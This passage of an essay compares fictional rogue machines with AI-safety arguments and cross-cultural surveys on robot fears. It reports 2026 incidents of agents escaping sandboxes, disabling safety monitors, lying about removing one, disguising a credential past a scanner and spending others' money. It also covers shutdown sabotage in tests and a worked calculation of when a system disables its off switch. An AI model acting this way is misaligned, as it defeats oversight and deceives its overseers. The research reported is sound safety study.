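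Astro Boy's looks suit Mori's theory better, because he is a large-eyed cartoon whom nobody could mistake for a real boy. *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* (MacDorman, 2025) summarises Mori's view as being that humanoid robots can win affection safely only if they stop short of being lifelike. But Astro Boy's feelings are much of his appeal, which doesn't fit the idea that feeling in a machine is simply unnerving. Evidence suggests that people can respond to such feelings with kindness. In the experiments of *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people playing games for money were more altruistic towards bots that seemed able to feel, and more trusting of bots that seemed able to plan and act.

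Astro Boy still needs someone to fight, so Tezuka gave him criminals and hostile robots. A story with a friendly machine in the lead can therefore add dangerous ones to the cast. In *WALL-E* (2008), a small rubbish-compacting robot, alone on an abandoned Earth, falls in love with a visiting probe. His opponent is a spaceship's autopilot with a red eye like HAL's, which is obeying a centuries-old order to keep humanity from going home. WALL-E communicates almost entirely in beeps and gestures, so a machine can carry a film with little speech. The character still has to want something, but a wish for company is enough.

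Of the three, Samantha in *Her* (2013) is the hardest for the psychological theories to explain. She is an operating system with a woman's voice and no body, and she talks about joy, jealousy and hurt. By Gray and Wegner's reasoning she should be deeply unnerving, and by Berent's she should look like a rebel. Instead, the lonely man who installs her falls in love with her. Perhaps her voice is so human that neither he nor the audience notices a mismatch, which would fit Jang and colleagues' finding about the chatbot with a human face.

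*Her* also has no villain. Samantha outgrows the man, talks to thousands of other people at once, and leaves with the other operating systems for a place she can't explain to him. Dihal says a machine with the qualities we hope for could do this. The director avoids Vinge's problem by having her leave before he has to show what she has become. The film has plenty of conflict without an enemy, so the need for conflict cannot explain why other film-makers so often make the machine an enemy.

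## What AI researchers fear, compared with the stories

The argument that worries many AI researchers starts from the fact that computers pursue the goal people actually give them, which is often slightly different from the one people had in mind. Like *Her*, the argument has no villain, and it doesn't depend on an arrogant maker, a resentful servant or a machine with human ambitions.

### Following the letter of a request

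Specification gaming means literally satisfying an instruction or score while defeating its purpose. *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience* (Trent, 2026) gives the example of a route planner that has to get someone to the airport as fast as possible. A human driver would know to stay on the road, but a program that minimises only time may choose a route straight through a park.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six real incidents involving its models. In one, someone had asked an unreleased model to solve a problem and cite a web source. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that the model got the right answer by using code, then uploaded its own file to the internet without permission so that it would have something to cite. This met the wording of the request but not its purpose, because people ask for a source so that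 they can check an answer against something independent.

Training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers have an agent attempt many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. If the program can't tell a shortcut from an honest solution, training reinforces both. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, thinks this may explain why OpenAI's agents cheated in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes him: "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway". Anthropic, whose agents also misbehaved, has been removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations*.

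### Clever systems and harmless goals

Ted Chiang wondered why a very intelligent machine would never ask whether its goal was a good one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had offered an answer in 2012 with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A strawberry-picking system could work out by reasoning how to cover the Earth in strawberry fields and what would happen to the people living there. But reasoning couldn't make it care about those people unless it already had a goal that their welfare served. Some philosophers disagree because they think anyone who fully understood morality would have a motive to follow it.

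Steven Pinker agrees with Bostrom that goals are separate from intelligence. Bostrom's thesis implies that intelligence won't prevent a machine from having a bad goal, not that the machine will have one. Their main disagreement is over whether a machine with a harmless goal could end up seeking power anyway.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Unless its designers took special care, he thought, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for people's safety, because these actions would help it play chess. Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same means are useful for very different goals. A system that searches for malaria drugs and a system that designs advertisements both need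 electricity and computing power. Neither will finish if someone wipes it or gives it a new goal halfway through. Both therefore have a reason to protect themselves, even if neither values survival for its own sake.

Melanie Mitchell's coffee-drinker doesn't try to conquer the world to get coffee, because a person wants many other things and conquest would take far more than coffee is worth. How strong a reason a machine has to protect itself depends on how much its task is worth to it and what it would have to give up for that protection.

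### An off switch in numbers

Suppose a system tries to get as many points as it can, and finishing its task earns 100. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, which would leave it with no points. It could disable the switch, but the time and effort would lower its score by 2 points.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80 points.
- If it disables the switch, it gets 100 − 2 = 98 points.

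So it disables the switch. In general, it will do so whenever

chance of shutdown × value of the task > cost of preventing shutdown

which here is 20 > 2. The chance of shutdown would have to fall below 2% before the system did better by leaving the switch alone. If the task were worth only 5 points, the left side would be 1 and the system would not bother, which is Mitchell's cup of coffee.

Its designers could try to change the result by also giving the system points for accepting a shutdown. The system earns those points only if someone switches it off, so they add 20% of their value to its expected score for leaving the switch alone.

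| Points for accepting shutdown | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 98 | Disable |
| 50 | 90 | 98 | Disable |
| 95 | 99 | 98 | Leave alone |
| 150 | 110 | 98 | Leave alone |

The system accepts shutdown once doing so is worth more than 90 points. But in the last row, where shutdown is worth 150 points and the task only 100, the system does best by getting someone to switch it off at once, for instance by alarming its operators. The designers therefore need to set the value of shutdown between 90 and 100 points. If the system finds a way to disable the switch that loses it only half a point, the range shrinks to between 97.5 and 100. More capable systems will presumably find ways that lose fewer points.

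Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues have explored a different remedy, making the system unsure what people want. Suppose it believes that people would press the switch only if finishing the task would do harm, which would count as −100. Leaving the switch alone still yields 80 points, but disabling it now yields 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 58, because the system would sometimes go on to do the harm. This works as long as the system trusts people's judgement about the task. If it becomes confident that it knows better, disabling the switch again yields 98 points, compared with 80 for leaving it alone.

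The example assumes that the system has information about the switch, can disable it, acts only to maximize its total points, and won't be caught. If there were a 30% chance that people would notice the tampering and shut the system down immediately, disabling the switch would yield only 68 points on average, and the system would leave it alone. Good monitoring can therefore keep even a badly designed system from disabling its switch, provided the system can't disable the monitoring too.

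Real AI models don't come with a list of points, so the arithmetic can't predict what they will do. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* describes a test from May 2025 by Palisade Research, a company that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Palisade gave several models easy maths problems, warned them that a shutdown message might arrive before they had finished, and asked them to allow it. In 100 runs each, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown 7 times, its codex-mini 12 times and its o4-mini once, while the models from Google, xAI and Anthropic always complied. A system that followed the arithmetic would have resisted every time or never. Palisade suspected that developers had accidentally rewarded the models for getting around obstacles, so the sabotage may have been a habit from training and less calculated than in the example, though it still prevented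 the shutdown.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The best-known incident of 2026 became public in July, when it emerged that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* summarises what outside investigators found. OpenAI had given the agents security tests to complete separately, each in a sandbox (a closed environment). Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and tried to interfere with the scoring. They also found a way onto the internet, and many of them reached Hugging Face while looking for anything that would help. Martin notes that OpenAI knew nothing about the incident until Hugging Face got in touch weeks later.

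OpenAI then began publishing other incidents, and by mid-October it had listed 19, most of them from May or June. Forlini describes a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data after a government website refused its request. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet online and made an unauthorised payment from it to complete a test. In its written reasoning, it considered whether it had permission, and concluded that somebody might steal the funds at any time and that the owner had "effectively abandoned" them.

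Two more cases followed on 20 October, both involving the systems OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. While repairing a testing system, it took this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not.

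Anthropic's report of 9 October describes similar behaviour. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of it as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. In one evaluation, a university's analysis tool returned an error, and Claude exploited a flaw in the university's server to complete the calculation. In another, Claude was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic thinks Claude was making up sample content. The police objected that the company had taken two months to detect and report the incident.

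Nearly all of these incidents look like over-persistence. The agents were trying to finish jobs that people had given them, and none of them stockpiled money or fought off an attempt to shut it down. The behaviour does resemble instrumental convergence in one respect, because the agents took network access, other people's passwords and money without permission, and these are useful for almost any task. Omohundro's chess robot would have done the same, though it would presumably not have stopped when the task was over.

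Some commentators go further and deny that the agents disobeyed anyone. Trent thinks such systems do exactly what people told them or allowed them to do. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), a law scholar argues that people who don't specify limits should not be surprised when software tries every option. That explains the police tip, since nobody had forbidden Claude to submit forms in that task. It doesn't explain a case in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), where an automated scanner kept blocking a login credential that a model needed. The model understood the limit, but it disguised the credential to get it past the scanner and stated that purpose both in its reasoning and to the user.

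Over-persistence also doesn't explain everything. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the monitoring cases might be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no "satisfying explanation" for them. The false denial is especially hard to explain as over-persistence, because the agent had already removed the monitor by then.

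The incident that sounds most like a revolt involved an unreleased OpenAI model, which inserted instructions to disregard its own constraints into notes to itself. OpenAI found 27 such notes. In a passage Martin quotes, the model described itself as an equal of the user, with "no obligation to be subservient". This would fit in the manifesto of Čapek's robots, although Radius wanted to be master over people and the model claimed only equality. The notes are a reason for concern about what the model might do, but they are far from an uprising.

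Researchers have found more rebellious behaviour when they looked for it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed AI models in fictional workplaces in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to 2025 tests in which models had blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. In one scenario, an AI working at a research laboratory had objected to an experiment on another AI, and the project leader had overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed the interference in 11. In one of those 11 runs, it reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the staff, who would probably restart it. It admitted what it had done when the project leader asked specific questions.

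Only one other model interfered secretly, and it did so once. Several others often stopped or altered the experiment without permission but told the team. This is the closest case here to a revolt, since the models overrode people because they disagreed with them. But the researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke failures, and Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

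### Would engineers really let it happen?

Pinker also objects to the technical case, separately from his remarks about alpha males. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls its scenarios "self-refuting". In one of his examples, an AI that has to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because it doesn't care whether people drown. He argues that this would require engineers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that is brilliant enough to transform the world but too dim to realise that nobody wanted a flood. Pinker considers weighing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker means to be part of intelligence itself, not extras that an engineer might forget to install.

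Pinker's argument about the dim machine assumes that a system which understands what people want will do it. But a confidence trickster understands his victim's wishes well and still cheats him. The agents of 2026 also seem to have understood more than a dim machine would. The model that took the hospital data repeatedly questioned in its reasoning whether its actions were ethical, and then continued. Both agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring first considered whether they should preserve it.

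Pinker could answer that a system that weighs things up so badly isn't very intelligent, but that would make "intelligent" mean something close to "well behaved", and a machine can be dangerous without being intelligent in that sense. The model that disguised the credential had been built for long research problems. It had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it was capable enough to find weaknesses in its sandbox.

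The argument about testing is stronger. Pinker notes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century, because engineers and governments learned from each failure. He expects AI to improve in the same way, through small steps and constant adjustment. Some of what happened in 2026 supports him. OpenAI noticed its research model misbehaving during limited internal use, paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that could interrupt the model's work. In replays of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. OpenAI also found that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

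Yet the same company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The existing tests had missed the research model's failures because earlier models stopped when they met a barrier. The attack on Hugging Face and most of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September happened while its systems were still in development or under test, so testing the systems first would not have prevented them. An Astra agent was responsible for the monitor that disappeared in October.

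Learning from accidents also requires somebody to notice them, and OpenAI discovered many of its incidents only months afterwards. Early accidents must also be small enough to learn from. So far they have been, and Anthropic considers the incidents in its October report to have had minimal real-world impact, according to Search Engine Journal. People who fear a catastrophe think the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system could be one that nobody gets to correct. Pinker thinks engineers would never give an untested machine so much control. They might not do it in one morning, as he puts it, but companies have been giving agents access to code, websites and money little by little, because access makes them more useful. In September, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved these problems well enough to keep expanding at full speed "for much longer".

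### Five stories beside the technical case

In the mid-20th century, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), used the stories of King Midas and the genie to explain why machines might not do what their users meant. Some old stories have therefore been part of the technical discussion almost from its beginning, while others fit it only partly.

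| Story | What happens | Shared with the technical concern | Added for drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas (Greek myth) | A god grants Midas's wish that everything he touches should turn to gold, including, it turns out, his food | The god does exactly what Midas asked, without malice | An instant result, and a god willing to undo it |
| The Sorcerer's Apprentice (Goethe's poem of 1797) | An apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets the spell that stops it and floods the house | A harmless task with no limit and no off switch | The apprentice chops the broom in two and gets two brooms; the master comes home and stops them |
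| HAL 9000 | HAL has to hide the purpose of the mission from two of the astronauts, makes an error, and starts killing the crew when they plan to disconnect it | Conflicting orders, and resistance to shutdown for the sake of a mission | The calm voice, the lip-reading, the plea that it is afraid |
| Skynet | A defence network becomes self-aware, and when its operators try to switch it off it starts a nuclear war | Resistance to shutdown by a system with too much power | Self-awareness as the cause, war on the whole species, robots with human bodies, time travel |
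| Ava | Her maker secretly tests whether she can persuade a visitor to help her escape; she does, and leaves the visitor locked in | A system that deceives the person evaluating it | Seduction, a beautiful body, a stabbing |

Midas asks for the wrong thing, whereas the apprentice asks for something sensible and can't stop it. The OpenAI agent that silenced the security alerts had been told not to send messages, and its user's difficulty was like the apprentice's. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher in Hyderabad, imagines an AI that has to cut a company's computing costs and does it by shutting down systems the company needs, which is closer to Midas's mistake. But neither Midas nor the apprentice faces a servant that anticipates his attempts to stop it. Instrumental convergence is mostly about that possibility.

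HAL comes closest to the whole technical argument, if one accepts the sequel's explanation of its behaviour. The 1968 film leaves the cause open, but in *2010* we learn that HAL was designed to report information accurately and secretly ordered to conceal some of it. A research model at OpenAI faced a milder version of this conflict. Someone told it to post the results of an experiment only on an internal chat system, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. HAL also tells the astronaut Dave Bowman that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. A system with a goal would have the same reason to resist being switched off, since it could not then achieve the goal. HAL's later pleading is moving, but a system could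 resist disconnection without fearing it.

Skynet has a sensible motive, avoiding shutdown, but chooses a bad method. Nuclear war would destroy the power stations it needs and kill the people who maintain them. The robots in *R.U.R.* make the same mistake when they kill the only people who could have made more robots. Skynet would do much better to copy itself quietly elsewhere. Researchers who expect a catastrophe would reply that people could still build a rival system later. A cautious machine might therefore eventually want to take away their power to do so, though it would still have no reason to build robots that look like human skeletons.

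Pictures of armed robots irritate many people who work on AI safety. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI, has complained about news articles that use them to illustrate warnings. He fears that the films make a real danger look silly, and he thinks such pictures suggest that AI will be dangerous only if it becomes conscious, turns evil and has a metal body. The technical case for concern requires none of these, and an AI could do harm through an internet connection instead of a body. Sceptics dislike the films for making an imaginary danger look real. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a column in the Los Angeles Times, describes the present alarm as an updated version of the *Terminator* scenario.

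*Ex Machina* portrays testing better than the *Terminator* films do. Ava's maker believes he is running the experiment, but Ava has worked out what he and the visitor each want from her. Lynch and colleagues face a version of this problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. It is unclear what Ava wants. She talks about visiting a busy street to watch people, which suggests a very human longing for freedom, but her maker also designed the test so that she passes by escaping, so she may simply have been completing her task.

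*WarGames* (1983), which is missing from the usual list, matches one group of incidents better than any of these. In the film, a teenager starts what he thinks is a computer game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer belongs to the American military, and it keeps playing after he switches off his own machine, without distinguishing the game from a real attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes how Claude attacked real companies during security evaluations in 2026. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system and it was online.

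## Whether the fear is Western, and whether stories cause it

Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice, HAL, Skynet and Ava all come from Europe or the United States, while Astro Boy, who protects people, comes from Japan. Many people have concluded that the fear of artificial beings is Western, and some add that Western stories taught it to people who would otherwise be at ease with machines. Either claim could be true without the other. Westerners could be more fearful for reasons unrelated to fiction, and fiction could frighten people equally everywhere, since Hollywood films reach most of the world.

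### Why Japan is supposed to be different

The usual explanation starts with religion. Shinto, Japan's original religion, derives from animism, the belief that spirits can live in objects. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, ask why a robot should not have a spirit if a stone or a tree can. Buddhism teaches that nothing has a soul of its own, so a lifelike machine would not take away a status people thought only they had. In the Bible, by contrast, God makes humans in his own image, so building a machine in the human image may seem like taking God's place. Makoto Nishimura, a pioneer of Japanese robotics, wrote in 1928 that if humans are the children of nature, artificial humans are "nature's grandchildren".

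Japanese stories seem to fit the idea that the fear is Western. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues observe in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (2007) that popular Japanese manga films also have villains, but do not cast humans as good and robots as bad. A good robot may fight an evil human or another robot.

In *Robot and ukiyo-e*, Sakura (2021) looked for the same contrast in pictures by searching Google for images of people with robots, using equivalent keywords in English and Japanese, and noting where the figures were looking. In the first English search, the person and the robot faced each other in 39 images and looked in the same direction in 12. In the Japanese search, they faced each other in 12 and looked in the same direction in 21. Sakura connects this with ukiyo-e, traditional Japanese prints in which a mother and child often look together at falling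 petals or a hazy moon, and suggests that Japanese people unconsciously treat robots as fellow members of society.

That is a lot to infer from where figures look in a few dozen images, many presumably by professional illustrators. Sakura also concedes that surveys do not support the popular belief. Most find no significant difference between Japan and the West in how much people like robots, and a few find slightly more dislike in Japan.

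The religious explanation also fits the older stories poorly. The golem comes from a strictly monotheistic tradition, yet the rabbis of the Talmud told of Rava's artificial man without alarm. Japanese stories are not uniformly friendly either, since the Japanese films in Andrew Maynard's count were darker than the American ones.

### Asking people about robots

Bartneck and colleagues asked 467 people from seven countries to rate 14 statements, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions", from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a more negative attitude. On the statements about interacting with robots, Americans were the least negative, averaging 1.49, followed by the British at 1.67 and the Japanese at 1.75. Mexicans averaged 3.64, but only 21 took part. The researchers concluded that, contrary to the stereotype, Japanese people worry about what robots might do to society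 and especially about emotional interactions with them.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion. On interaction, the Japanese did not differ statistically significantly from the Americans, and they were significantly less negative than the Chinese and the Germans. On emotions, the Japanese had the highest average, but only their difference from the Germans was significant, and only barely.

The sample is also a problem. Bartneck and colleagues recruited 230 of the participants through online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and these fans were friendlier to robots than the other participants. They made up 63% of the Americans and 60% of the Japanese, but 38% of the Germans and 24% of the Mexicans. Nationality still mattered after the analysis allowed for this, though the order of the countries is less certain. The published averages are also inconsistent. The overall American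 score of 1.49 is lower than both the score for American fans and the score for American non-fans, which is impossible for a simple average.

Two comparisons of Britain and Japan disagreed about which country views humanoid robots more negatively. In *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues asked 335 people how they would feel about humanoid robots becoming widespread. The British were less negative overall, but did not want robots to do anything that calls for empathy, caring or independent decisions. In *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn ran a later online survey and found the British more negative.

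The questionnaire may be part of the trouble. *The Frankenstein syndrome questionnaire* (Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn, 2013) compared a Japanese sample with a Western one. The attitudes that the questionnaire measures were related to one another in a more structured way among the Westerners, whose answers also varied more with age and gender. If answers to the same statements are related differently in two groups, a difference in average scores may not mean that one group is more afraid.

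Nomura and colleagues also found no link between attitudes to humanoid robots and religious commitment. This counts against the religious explanation only if that explanation depends on personal belief. MacDorman and colleagues think it does not, because few Japanese people today take Shinto or Buddhism literally, but ideas from both still influence how people see technology. In interviews, however, Japanese researchers often gave animism as the reason for their country's acceptance of robots, yet none admitted to being an animist. They may have been repeating a common claim about Japan.

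### Measuring what people don't say

People who think of their country as fond of robots may answer questionnaires accordingly. MacDorman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the implicit association test, which measures reaction times instead of opinions. They emailed random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 479 Americans and 237 Japanese took part.

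In one version of the test, silhouettes of robots, people, weapons and harmless objects appear on a screen. The participant first presses one key for robots and weapons and another for people and harmless objects. Then the pairing changes, so that robots share a key with harmless objects. Someone who associates robots with weapons will be faster in the first part. The score is roughly the difference in average reaction time between the two parts, divided by how much that person's times vary, so zero means no association either way. The other version uses pleasant and unpleasant words instead of weapons and harmless objects.

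The table gives the results for men, who made up 95% of the Japanese group.

| Measure | Osaka | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference (below zero means people over robots) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Stated warmth towards robots | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Robots with pleasant words (below zero means people seem more pleasant) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Robots with weapons (above zero means a link) | 0.15 | 0.23 |

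The Japanese stated slightly friendlier attitudes toward robots than the Americans did, but the two groups had identical results in the test with pleasant words. Both groups linked robots with weapons, the Americans somewhat more, even though both had said that people were more threatening than robots. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that something other than attitude explains why Japan has adopted so many robots. They suggested that employment practices may be one reason, since Japanese companies that automated usually retrained their workers, whereas American companies more often dismissed them.

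An association between robots and weapons need not reflect a belief about robots. MacDorman and colleagues warn that people can pick up associations from their culture without agreeing with them. Someone could pick up this one from a *Terminator* poster, which shows a robot holding a gun.

### Chatbots and human minds

The clearest evidence of a cultural difference concerns chatbots. In a 2025 study, psychologists in Canada asked 984 adults living in China, Japan and the United States how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Americans expected to enjoy the stranger more than the chatbot, and Chinese participants expected the reverse. Chinese and Japanese participants attributed more human qualities to technology than Americans did, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in how much they expected to enjoy the chatbot.

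The result fits poorly with the projection argument, because in these samples people who saw more humanity in machines looked forward more to talking to them. The effect may depend on which human traits people imagine, since a companion and a tyrant both have minds. Causation could also run the other way, because people who enjoy talking to chatbots may come to see them as human. The Japanese participants still had some unease, and when they read about someone who had bonded with a chatbot, they were put off by its being a chatbot about as much as the Americans were.

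Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked people to imagine their ideal AI. Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling it and more about feeling connected to it, while African Americans resembled both groups. If Cave and Dihal are right that control decides whether people feel hope or fear, people who care less about control should be less afraid. The surveys were exploratory, though, and they asked about an ideal AI, which by definition nobody needs to fear.

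### Who worries about AI now

Larger surveys measure attitudes to AI in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a 2020 survey of 142 countries that found divides between East and West. More recent polls also show large differences between countries, but these do not follow an East-West divide.

Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries in the first half of 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. That share was lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%), according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

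The low South Korean figure does not mean that South Koreans are enthusiastic. In New Space Economy's *New Poll*, 61% of people in South Korea were equally concerned and excited, compared with 55% in Japan and 53% in Germany. Japan is close to Germany on this measure.

Ipsos, another polling company, found a split within the West. In its 30-country poll, people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia were more nervous about AI than people in the largest economies of the European Union (Booth, *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds*, 2025). The old stories would not lead us to expect this split, since Hoffmann's Olimpia and Goethe's enchanted broom are German, and Shelley set Victor's experiment in Germany. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports the same pattern in 2026. In Japan that year, 47% of people were excited about products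 that use AI and 31% were anxious (PR Times, *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives*, 2026).

Several explanations compete with the cultural one:

- **Trust in government.** Booth notes that the split appears to follow how far people trust their governments to regulate AI. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to do this, against 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Pew also found that people who were keener on AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it, but keenness could lead to trust as easily as trust to keenness.
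- **Income.** People in richer countries have heard more about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, but only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, and people rarely worry much about something they have barely heard of. This may help to explain India, but not South Korea, which is rich.
- **Economic growth.** People who have seen technology make their families better off within a generation may expect AI to do the same. That would suit India and South Korea, though Japan has grown slowly for decades.
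- **Distrust of the economy.** Ipsos connects American pessimism with a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". This is close to Ted Chiang's view that most fears of AI are fears about capitalism.

*Conditional Values* (2026), which covers 24 national samples, brings these explanations together. Optimism about science and technology in general was the clearest predictor of a favourable view of AI, in combination with conditions that varied by country. If so, much of what the polls measure is an attitude to technology in general, rather than a particular fear of artificial beings. None of the polls separates fear of a machine revolt from other worries about AI, such as losing a job.

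Attitudes toward AI have also changed faster than any tradition could. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes Japan as a "case study in AI trust takeoff", where the shares of people using ChatGPT and Gemini each rose by 15.5 points in a year and trust rose too. Shinto did not change in that year, so it is unlikely to explain the rise in Japan. For seventy years, AI has been the villain in about half of the films that feature it, so films cannot easily explain why American concern grew by 15 points in five years.

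### Whether fiction changes minds

Stories could still have raised the general level of fear long before the polls began. Evidence for that has to come from studies of individual people, and most of these cannot show whether stories cause fear. The British survey by Cave and colleagues, for example, asked people only once which ideas about AI they had come across and how they felt about them. People who have heard about robot uprisings may worry because of what they heard, or they may notice such stories because they already worry.

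Experiments can give better evidence, because they assign the treatment at random. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describe in Good Authority an experiment on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of frightening the public with science fiction. Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Half said which science fiction films and series they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons, and the other half answered in the reverse order. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" affected the answers.

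Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the public as a whole. Carpenter had also found no significant effect from the phrase in an earlier survey, and concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever campaigners call them. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. Few participants mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

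A result of "no significant effect" leaves room for a small one. Suppose opinion on the weapons is evenly divided and each half of the sample contains 500 people. The margin of error for the difference between the halves is

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 500 + 0.25 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points. If the reminder had changed the minds of 3 people in every 100, the experiment would probably have missed it.

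The experiment also tested the effect of a reminder, while the larger question is how decades of films affect people. Almost every American already knows what a killer robot is supposed to look like, so a question about films may add nothing to what they have absorbed. The stronger opposition among fans doesn't establish a long-term effect, because they weren't randomly assigned to be fans and may already have thought more about technology and war.

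Other American researchers tested the effect of pictures in a national survey. Participants saw either no image or images of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. They also saw either no text or a message that presented AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, or as both. The messages could change support for AI, but the pictures made a difference only in combination with a message, so a frightening robot at the top of an article may matter less than what the article says.

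Survey results are mixed on whether people who watch more science fiction are warier of technology. The science fiction fans in Young and Carpenter's study were warier of autonomous weapons, but people who watch more science fiction tend to be more favourable to AI in general and to gene editing. In a survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, they were also more favourable to technology for uploading human minds to computers, even after the researchers allowed for age, politics, education and overall viewing. Historians of film have found that *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality, helped to create enthusiasm for the technology.

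### What stories supply

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) suggests that researchers have been looking for the wrong effect. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what future they expected.

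The students came up with bad futures easily, often giving the title of a film instead of a description. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vague, mostly today's conveniences with more robots doing the housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap". One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who thought it had not influenced them.

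Few of the students took the films as forecasts. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most believed it exaggerates something true, and many thought its disasters were one or two hundred years away. A few had become more optimistic about AI in reaction to the gloom. In the later interviews, students relied more on their own experience with chatbots and talked more about misinformation and jobs.

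This was a small sample of young, educated people in one city, and interviews can't show what caused a belief. Asking people to describe a terrible future also invites them to describe a film plot. But the distinction between what people can picture and what they expect would explain why the experiments find so little effect. Stories may give worried people images for their fear without doing much to cause it. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like science fiction, in which case the stories would sometimes reduce fear.

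### What would settle it

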